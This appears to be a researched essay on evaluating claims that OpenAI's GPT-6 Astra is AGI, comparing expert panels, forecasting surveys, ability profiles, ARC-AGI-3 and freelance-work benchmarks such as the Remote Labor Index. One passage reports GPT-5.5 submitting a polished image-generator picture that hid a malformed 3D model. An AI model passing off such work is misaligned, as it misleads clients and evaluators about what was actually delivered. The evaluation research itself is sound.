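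A week after the launch, AGI Society, a research body with its own conference and journal, reported that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. It therefore compared Astra's published results with many of the tests researchers have proposed, and said that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. For Turing's imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting Astra with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, because the company says a different, more capable internal model produced the proof. Combining the achievements of several narrower systems could make a company appear to have one general system.

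Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, answered Huang with a criterion set in advance. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had listed ten very different tasks and agreed that a system able to do at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Anyone can check a claim against such a list, whatever they think of the tasks on it.

### What people mean when they vote no

Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) asked two Australian researchers about Brockman's claim, and both rejected it. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would eat his hat if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a prediction that testers could show to be wrong.

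Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that no definition or measurement of AGI is stable enough to support a verdict. She asked which humans a system must be smarter than, at what, and with which tools. She also asked why economic value should define general intelligence when it leaves out ethical judgement and care. A panel that included both Johnson and Walsh would record two votes against. Better results from Astra might change Walsh's vote, but no test result could answer Johnson's objection, because it applies to any system called AGI.

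OpenAI's leaders also express different views on AGI. Altman had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term". *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, in Tom's Hardware, describes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as more cautious than Huang because he wrote that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour".

Some people would accept only part of the claim, and a yes-or-no ballot would lose most of their answer. Mondaq's *Special Edition*, a newsletter for business leaders, divides AGI into four thresholds. It considers the first, reasoning and combining knowledge, already met. It considers the second, acting in the world to produce results, a long way off, especially in complex and unfamiliar settings. The other two concern inner experience and moral behaviour.

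Others object to the evidence rather than the definition. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers warn that Astra's record scores depended on heavily optimised prompts. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, had already concluded in February that earlier models were AGI, so their conclusion does not depend on Astra.

### A majority of forecasters

Including a definition in a survey question can avoid some of this confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events).

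In April and May 2026 the institute asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. As described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI here means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- **Ability:** it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard is how well professionals performed in 2025.
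- **Cost:** running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The years assume that a majority eventually agrees, so 2050 isn't the date by which the experts think agreement is likely. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 20% chance of agreement by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which would put the even-odds date in the late 2050s. This is approximate because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person.

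The definition is far more demanding than most that people apply to Astra. Failure in a single occupation would disqualify a system. OpenAI's internal mathematics model couldn't qualify either, however capable it was, until customers could buy it. A system that did everything required at six times the cost of human labour would become AGI if its price fell enough, even if its abilities stayed the same. So although Brockman and the median expert are 24 years apart on the date of AGI, they may agree about what Astra can do.

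The definition shifts within the institute's own post. A footnote describes AGI as the first commercial system to outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and does not mention cost. Beating the best person in a field is much harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, so a panelist using the footnote's definition could reasonably have given a later year.

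### Agreeing that AGI exists

Even with a fixed definition, a panel's vote can be wrong about whether AGI exists. A system might meet both conditions in 2040, while most panelists remain unconvinced until 2045 because nobody has tested it in every occupation. Or an impressive product might persuade most of the panel before anyone discovers that it can't do an actuary's work. A panelist forecasting the vote should answer 2045 if they expect AGI in 2040 and five years of argument about it.

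The institute asks about agreement because forecasters need an observable event, and a vote will take place on a known date whether or not anyone has settled how to measure AGI. But forecasters must then predict both what machines will be able to do and how their colleagues will vote.

When a definition of AGI has several conditions, a majority can also accept each one without a majority agreeing that all of them are met. Suppose that 60 of 100 panelists think the ability condition is met and 60 think the cost condition is met, but only 30 think both are. Each condition would pass, yet 70 panelists would vote that AGI doesn't exist. The panel's verdict would then depend on whether the organisers ask about each condition separately or about AGI as a whole.

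The institute has already drawn criticism for another question of this kind. In 2025 it asked what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the wording and argues that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI.

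*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, describes a separate problem with interpreting the answers. If every panelist expects 60% of the others to choose "moderate", they are all nearly certain that "moderate" will get the most votes, so it is wrong to report their answers as a 60% chance of moderate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, originally contained this mistake, and the institute corrected both the post and its report. The AGI question avoids the problem by asking for a probability.

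### How far the experts can be trusted

Surveys of AI experts agree on little except that AGI is now expected sooner than it used to be. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five kinds of expert. It finds that every group had moved its estimates earlier in recent years and that AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion, but it treats none of the forecasts as especially reliable.

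*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured the disagreement in LEAP's early rounds. About half of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and half from differences between experts. The great majority of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions.

Those leaders have an interest in dramatic predictions, but so far the panel seems to have been too cautious on some questions. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 4% a year. OpenAI announced a solution to one such problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, though AGI Society noted at the time that the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny.

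In another case, panelists in the spring 2026 survey predicted the length of the longest software tasks that an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

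The experts update their forecasts, but slowly. Over nine months, those who answered both times raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. These results don't show when AGI will exist, since a panel could be too slow to recognise progress in mathematics and software and still be right about the remaining occupations. But a panel that recognises progress late would probably also recognise AGI late, so its no vote is weaker evidence against AGI than it looks.

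### Whether a panel could do better than a test

A panel could have an advantage over all the graders in earlier sections, who saw only the submitted work, if it had access to the developer's records. IMO coordinators couldn't tell how much human help a system had received, and conference referees couldn't tell how many drafts a company had thrown away, but such a panel could find out both. It could also ask what was in the training data, examine failures as well as successes, and commission a new test if it suspected developers had trained for the old one.

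If a panel uses this flexibility to add a requirement after a system has met the previous ones, the developer can fairly complain that the standard keeps moving. But a panel that can't add requirements is applying a fixed test and loses much of its advantage.

There is also a mathematical argument for asking many people, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If 11 panelists each have a 70% chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority is right about 92% of the time. But if panelists are more often wrong than right, a larger panel does worse. When each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 only about 2%. Experts who read the same papers and saw the same demonstrations are also far from independent, so a large panel may contain only a few separate opinions.

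Condorcet's argument assumes that everyone is answering the same question. Suppose instead that nine panelists agree on every fact about a system, including that it outperforms people at most paid work without supervision but can't store long-term memories. Five of them define AGI by paid work and four by the full range of an adult's abilities, so they vote 5–4 that it is AGI. If someone who holds the other definition replaces one of the five, the next vote is 5–4 against, even though the system hasn't changed.

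Whoever selects the members can therefore decide a close vote without changing anyone's judgement. Kapor and Kurzweil guarded against this by giving each side of their bet a seat on the committee that picks the judges. They published more about how they would choose their three judges than OpenAI and Microsoft published about their panel, whose verdict could have ended a revenue-sharing agreement.

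It isn't clear who would be competent to serve on such a panel. A lawyer can judge a brief because she has written many and seen which succeed, but nobody has practice in recognising AGI, and no panel has a record of past verdicts to check. The Mondaq newsletter says that its author is far from an expert in all the relevant fields, and that nobody else is an expert in all of them either.

Many of the people who come closest to qualifying for such a panel now work for AI companies. Hashim (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas had left academic jobs for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind, and that two philosophers had joined Google DeepMind. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of a professor in a field such as economics or philosophy. The companies also offer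 access to unreleased models. Panel organisers may therefore have to choose between people with a financial interest in the answer and people who have never had inside access to the newest systems.

A panel described as independent can still have conflicts of interest. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleges that a United Nations panel on AI, described as independent, had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. That panel wasn't voting on AGI, and ties to donors don't prove that anyone's judgement was biased. But OpenAI and Microsoft didn't publish the names of their panelists, so outsiders couldn't check them for such ties.

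A panel could address several of these problems by publishing its members' names, financial interests and definitions of AGI before it examined a system, then reporting a separate finding under each definition. The nine panelists in the example would then agree unanimously that the system meets the first definition and fails the second, and replacing one of them would not change either finding.

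## Tests that profile abilities or set unfamiliar problems

A panel that reports separate findings under each definition needs evidence for each, and grades for finished work provide only part of that evidence. For example, a lawyer who grades a brief can't tell whether its author would remember the case next week. Some researchers have therefore replaced the grader's overall verdict with separate tests of many abilities, while others set problems that a system can't have practised.

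### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues score each of ten abilities out of 10 and describe how to test all of them. The table gives examples, with the points GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned. AP exams are university-level exams for US high-school students, and the GRE is an exam for applicants to graduate school.

| Ability | Examples of tests | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Top marks in AP exams | 8 | 9 |
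| Reading and writing | A GRE essay; finding typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic puzzles; sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Questions about a film of up to three hours | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story, a face or a procedure days later | 0 | 0 |
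| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses of a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotating or folding shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech; repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying text; reacting to a sound or image | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The marking is coarse. In science, a system earns one point for top marks in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and two points for top marks in two or all three. One of the reasoning tests is Raven's Progressive Matrices, which involves finding the rule behind a grid of shapes. The system takes it once in pictures and once in words. On each version, it earns one point for scoring at or above the human median and two for reaching the 90th percentile.

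A well-educated adult at the 85th percentile would therefore lose two of the four points and miss the 100% that signifies AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a perfect score describes a "highly proficient" person, not simply someone with a degree. Many people whom everyone considers generally intelligent would score below 100%.

The memory tests add the most to what graders can see. An examiner tells the system something, such as a 3,000-word story or the rules of an invented cipher. After the system has had 48 hours' worth of other experience, she opens a new session, turns off external tools such as web search, and asks it to summarise the story or use the cipher. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on every part of this ability.

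Developers can hide such a gap with workarounds that Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". For example, a model that can take in a lot of text at once can reread a whole codebase as needed instead of remembering it. This takes a lot of computation, and it fails on tasks that build up weeks of context. A professional who grades one finished document would never notice the gap.

A year after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it didn't show whether Astra shares GPT-5's gaps. Anyone scoring Astra would first have to decide what counts as its own memory. If Astra kept notes in a file between sessions, as Brockman suggested a model could, an evaluator might count the file as part of the system or disable access to it as an external tool, and that choice could change the score by up to ten points.

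### Applying human tests to machines

This profile still needs graders to mark the essay, judge whether the system's voice sounds natural, and decide whether it has grasped the point of a film. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to publish different estimates of the score, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. But each judgement accounts for at most a few points of the score.

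A more serious problem is that a few tasks may not represent a whole ability. A person's score on one task helps predict their scores on related tasks, but this may not hold for an AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this for reasoning tests, and so give reasoning no more weight than any other ability. The same caution should apply within each ability, where the scoring still relies on small samples, such as two AP subjects for all of science.

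Aguilera Briones adds that the theory behind the ten abilities originated independently, but somebody chose how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and what to certify. These choices need to be disclosed as much as the ones a company makes when it designs its own test. He also finds it unclear whether answering prompts is enough or the system must act on its own initiative.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that the review of 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* found that more than half used a contested definition of what they measured, or none at all. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues at least state their definition and show which parts of it a system fails. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* finds it surprising that AI researchers debated general intelligence for so long with little reference to the psychologists who had been measuring it.

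The AGI Score lacks predictive validity, meaning evidence that it predicts how a system will perform elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it isn't a direct predictor of automation. A system that scores 80 points might be able to do most office jobs or very few.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed another profile in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. It also has ten parts, which they call cognitive faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, resisting impulses and switching strategies). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine several of the eight.

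The categories here include learning but not mathematics. Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a faculty either, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to measure it on every task.

Their main improvement is the comparison with people, which works in three stages:

1. Testers give the system many tasks that isolate each faculty. They keep the tasks private, and an independent third party audits both the tasks and the results.
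2. A large sample of people does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The sample is demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
3. For each faculty, testers calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

The result is a percentile for each of ten faculties, each with a margin of error. A system that fell clearly behind people in even one faculty would be shown not to match the generality of human intelligence. Burnell and colleagues don't name a level that would establish AGI, and they would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties.

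They write that a system above the median in every faculty matches at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but not of all ten together. If people's scores followed a normal distribution and any two faculties correlated at 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. A system just above every median would also outperform only about one person in eleven in all ten. Organisers who required an AI system to be above every median would be requiring something most people can't do.

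*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* doesn't apply its framework to any real system. Its three example profiles are hypothetical, because good private tests don't yet exist for many of the abilities it lists. Alongside the paper, Google DeepMind announced $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five abilities where they are most lacking: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

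*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes Turn Bench, a set of short games that was one of the winning entries in executive functions. In some of the games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five days of game time on a farm that could no longer be finished in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then concluded "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

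An expert who read only the first half of that response might have praised the model's insight, but the game's score depended on what the model did next. However, only five people tried Turn Bench, far fewer than the large representative sample that Burnell and colleagues want. zxsimon also doubts that scores on such games carry over to real tasks, and points out that a model's score depends on how testers prompt it as well as on its ability.

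In November Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which doesn't score the ten faculties. It has 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). It measures whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, not just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A model that gets a question right 95% of the time will get it right ten times in a row only about 60% of the time, and a grader who sees a single answer will usually miss this unreliability.

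### How ARC-AGI-3 compares a system with people

Profiles cover many abilities with mostly familiar kinds of tasks. ARC-AGI-3 tests far fewer abilities, but with tasks that the system hasn't seen. The test, from the organisation ARC Prize, puts the player into a turn-based game without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, infer the goal, and then plan how to reach it. The games require only basic knowledge that people share, so a large vocabulary or legal training doesn't help.

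ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the human comparison. About 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize didn't select for skill at puzzles, played the games before the launch. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it. If that median is 40, a system that takes 80 actions is half as efficient. The median excludes people who gave up, so it describes a successful player rather than the average member of the public. Although people can solve every game, some individuals may not be able to.

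Counting actions shows how much practice a system needs inside the game. A program that tried every possible move might eventually finish a level, but it would use far more actions than a person. The action count comes much closer to measuring Chollet's idea of intelligence than a mark for a finished report does, because the mark doesn't show how many attempts came before the report.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how these tests can also help researchers find where a model went wrong. ARC Prize records every run along with the model's reasoning, so researchers can compare each step with a winning strategy. They used AI coding tools for much of this comparison, and those tools may also make mistakes.

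### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, ARC Prize reported two best scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference is mostly due to the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test.

With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

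The table shows Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, so the 99.9% isn't one lucky result among six. The model seems able to solve nearly all the games, but it often failed when it had to choose in advance which thoughts to keep.

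The right score depends on what is being compared. ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the fair comparison between companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface, and it believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. But the human players could remember their thinking from a moment earlier, so the Provider Adapter arguably gives a fairer comparison with them. Burnell and colleagues would also test a system as a whole, including its built-in tools. They acknowledge that, awkwardly, a model would then count as more intelligent when somebody improved the software around it, even though the model itself had not changed.

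They suggest giving human participants the same tools as the AI system. ARC Prize did not do this when it ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra built separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting the guards' movements. The human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratchpad, so ARC Prize treats that performance as the combined work of the model and its tools.

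Anyone who cites a score from such a test needs to say which harness produced it. But even the lower of Astra's two scores is more than 100 times the best result from March, so the choice of harness alone can't account for the progress.

### Why a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI

Astra finished the games efficiently. In the Provider Adapter runs at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, because even a successful model might need to explore much more. ARC Prize now says that once a frontier model works out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

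This is stronger evidence of an ability to learn than anything in GDPval or an olympiad. Someone who accepts Chollet's definition can't dismiss it as stored skill the way Chollet dismissed Deep Blue's chess.

ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It uses each test to look for remaining gaps between AI systems and people, so a success shows only that this test no longer detects one. ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't raise the standard after Astra met it.

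The games are also limited. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, each game has a definite goal, even if the player has to discover it, and a wrong guess wastes only a few actions. Real work is often different. A manager may not know what she wants, and a client may react differently to the same proposal on another day.

Hendrycks and colleagues relate ARC-AGI-3 to adaptation, the part of on-the-spot reasoning in which GPT-5 scored zero. Adaptation is worth one of the AGI Score's 100 points, so even perfect play on ARC-AGI-3 would raise the score very little.

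The count of actions also leaves out earlier experience, which Chollet's definition would include. For Astra, that experience is all its training. ARC Prize (2026) says nobody can memorise the games because it keeps some of them hidden. This prevents a model from copying solutions, but a developer could still train it on thousands of similar games. The model would then start a new game with a lot of relevant practice that the human players may not have had.

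### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Marcus and Brundage's list of ten tasks covers more varied work than ARC-AGI-3. They wrote it at the end of 2024 for a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing a persuasive legal brief without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. Three others require a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, each with little or no human involvement.

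A system needs at least eight of the ten, so it must manage at least one of those three, which hardly any person could do. This requirement makes a false pass less likely than in most tests, but a system with the full range of an ordinary adult's abilities would fail.

Several of the tasks also depend on graders' judgment, such as whether a brief is persuasive or a novel deserves a prize. Literary judges disagree at least as much as conference referees do.

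The bet runs until the end of 2027, so any current score is only an estimate. Even the more exact tasks leave room for disagreement, such as turning written proofs into a form that a computer can check. According to AGI Society, OpenAI used Astra to do this for its Navier–Stokes proof, though critics dispute that the new version matches the written one. The Riemann proof might qualify as a Nobel-calibre discovery, unless Alpöge's part in it rules it out, but it would count for Claude, not Astra.

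### Which false passes these tests prevent

Tests with fixed rules for success remove most false passes that depend on impressing a grader, because neither a persona nor neat slides can help a system win a game or raise a score of zero for memory. Hidden games also prevent a system from passing with stored answers, as unpredictable questions do in Shieber's argument. If organisers set a minimum for each ability, as a profile allows, a system with GPT-5's lack of long-term memory would fail however well it wrote.

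None of these designs prevents a developer from training for the type of test. ARC-AGI-3 scores went from almost nothing to almost perfect in six months. The scores don't show whether models became much better at learning in general, developers found out how to prepare them for this kind of game, or both. ARC Prize could learn more by testing Astra on a kind of problem that OpenAI didn't know about when it trained the model, but it could use each kind only once.

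Like GDPval, an ability profile leaves some tasks untested. It samples more widely than a set of professional tasks, but Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance. They expect, for example, that a system that can't plan will struggle with long projects, and that one that lacks social understanding will struggle to deal with people. Even a system that scored well in all ten faculties would need separate tests of the work its users wanted it to do.

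## What happens when highly graded systems do real work

A high grade is more convincing evidence of general ability if the system that earned it also succeeds at work that nobody designed as a test. Researchers have begun to check this using projects that professionals had already completed for clients or employers. AI companies have also started to publish how often AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, succeed at the jobs staff give them.

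### Freelance projects and the reasonable client

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from 240 projects. Most came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 11.5 hours and $200 per project, though some took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis.

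In one project, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one. The agent receives the client's brief, a photograph of the ring and a table of its specifications. It has to deliver a 3D model and photorealistic images in two colours of gold.

Three evaluators, who are trained workers or subject experts, judge the results instead of the original clients. Each compares the agent's work with the professional's and judges whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work, and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work is acceptable and at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

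The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% in GDPval, OpenAI's blind comparison of AI and professional work. The higher figure is weak evidence of how reliably they recognise a success, because nearly all the agents' work failed. Two evaluators who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and GPT-5's was 1.7%. Manus's successes were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Across all agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. One video ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. Agents did better at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

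By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had completed 15.8% of 240 freelance projects, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that an early figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the researchers had finished. GPT-5.5 completed only about 15 projects and Opus 4.8 about 20, so Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 could be due to chance.

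Better tools also account for part of the rise. In the new runs, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5), up from $30 at the launch. A second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The Center for AI Safety hasn't separated the effect of these changes from that of better models.

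### A convincing picture of a missing model

One RLI project asked for a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but had made it with an image generator. The 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. An evaluator who looked only at the picture would have given it a good mark.

The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge that could open the files itself. The researchers adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate on older models matched the human rate of about 3%, then gave it work by two newer models:

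| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, but it more than doubled the scores, and passing a threshold depends on the score. The researchers think the judge misses faults because, like the agents, it struggles to operate professional software. Human graders may also miss faults if they don't have time to open every file, and RLI's evaluators spent only 11 minutes on a typical project.

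### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley, also uses finished professional projects. More than 250 experts helped build it, and many submitted work that had taken them days or weeks. The tasks include laying out a circuit board, analysing brain scans and calculating legal fees from a billing register. Scripts do most of the scoring, comparing the agent's output with a hidden reference rather than assessing whether a client would be satisfied. In many tasks, one serious error, such as a path that would make a cutting machine's tool collide with something, reduces the whole score to zero.

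In the first results from *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026), published in June, GPT-5.5 fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks and Fable 5 completed 22.0%. No combination of model and harness completed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. Partial success was much more common. On the easiest tasks, GPT-5.5 earned 65% of the available credit on average but fully completed only 38% of them.

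Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7. About three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, so the model seemed to lack professional knowledge more than skill at operating the computer. A lawyer who saw only its best briefs would have had no reason to expect failures of this kind.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in November 2026 with 45.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%. These scores come from a revised set of 122 tasks, on which models do better. On the earlier set, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* reports 38.2% for Opus 5.5 and 34.2% for Astra. The best score therefore rose by about 14 percentage points on roughly the same tasks, from 24% to 38.2%, and the apparent jump from 24% to 46% exaggerates the progress.

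The strict scoring can be unfair to an agent that solves a problem well but differently from the reference. It also limits what work the test can include. Professionals often get requests like "design a game with monsters," but Sun and colleagues would reject this one because no script can check it. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game exactly.

### The same models on three tests

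GPT-5.5 has a score on all three tests. The table includes three other models with scores on both GDPval and Agents' Last Exam. For a fairer comparison, the Agents' Last Exam figures all come from runs in the same harness, OpenClaw, which is why GPT-5.5's score is slightly below 24.0%.

| Model | GDPval, wins or ties | Agents' Last Exam, full passes | RLI, automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 21.1% | 6.3% |
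| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 20.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 15.1% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 14.1% | – |

GDPval ranks the four models in the same order as Agents' Last Exam, so its scores seem to indicate which model is better at professional work, though four models are too few to prove this and some of the gaps are small. But the absolute scores differ greatly. GPT-5.5 easily clears a 50% threshold on GDPval, yet completes only about one in sixteen freelance projects.

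The greater length of RLI projects can't explain most of the gap. An average RLI project took a professional 29 hours, about four times as long as a GDPval task, and systems did worse on GDPval's longer tasks in 2025. Within RLI, however, the Center for AI Safety found that success doesn't fall as projects get longer. Some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, are too hard for every model, while models can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours. Length may still matter among projects of the same kind.

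Missing instructions don't explain much of it either. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when researchers shortened its briefs, but RLI's briefs and files contain everything the professional needed. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes the tasks in both tests as well defined and relatively self-contained. Brand and Burnham expect progress on such tests to correlate with usefulness but don't think high scores would show that AI could take over whole professions.

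The need to finish the whole job probably matters more. Suppose a project has 17 parts, and an agent does each one acceptably 85% of the time. If the failures are independent, all 17 are acceptable only about 6% of the time. The partial credit on Agents' Last Exam fits this pattern. *DeliverBench* (2026), a newer test of multi-stage projects, also distinguishes producing good professional documents from doing work in which later steps depend on earlier results. For example, an error in a floor plan spoils every picture based on it.

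The kind of work differs too. Much of RLI is design, 3D modelling, video and audio work, where an agent has to look at or listen to its output to find faults. Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval concentrates on tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. Grading may also contribute to the gap in scores. OpenAI didn't say whether people or its automated grader produced the 84.9%, and the Center for AI Safety's experiment shows how much an AI judge can overrate new models.

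Whether a low RLI score counts against AGI depends on the definition. OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is hard to reconcile with a low score. But a low score doesn't show that a system lacks a person's range of abilities, because hardly any well-educated adult could design jewellery, animate an advertisement and draw architectural plans to a professional standard, and an ordinary person might complete very few of the 240 projects. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system can do work that involves talking to clients or belonging to a team, because RLI excludes both.

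### Research and engineering inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have published data on tasks that their own employees give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the public needs such data to understand how AI is speeding up research inside the companies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that researchers were giving agents longer and more complex work, and that success rates had generally risen across several levels of difficulty. Agents rarely did high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention.

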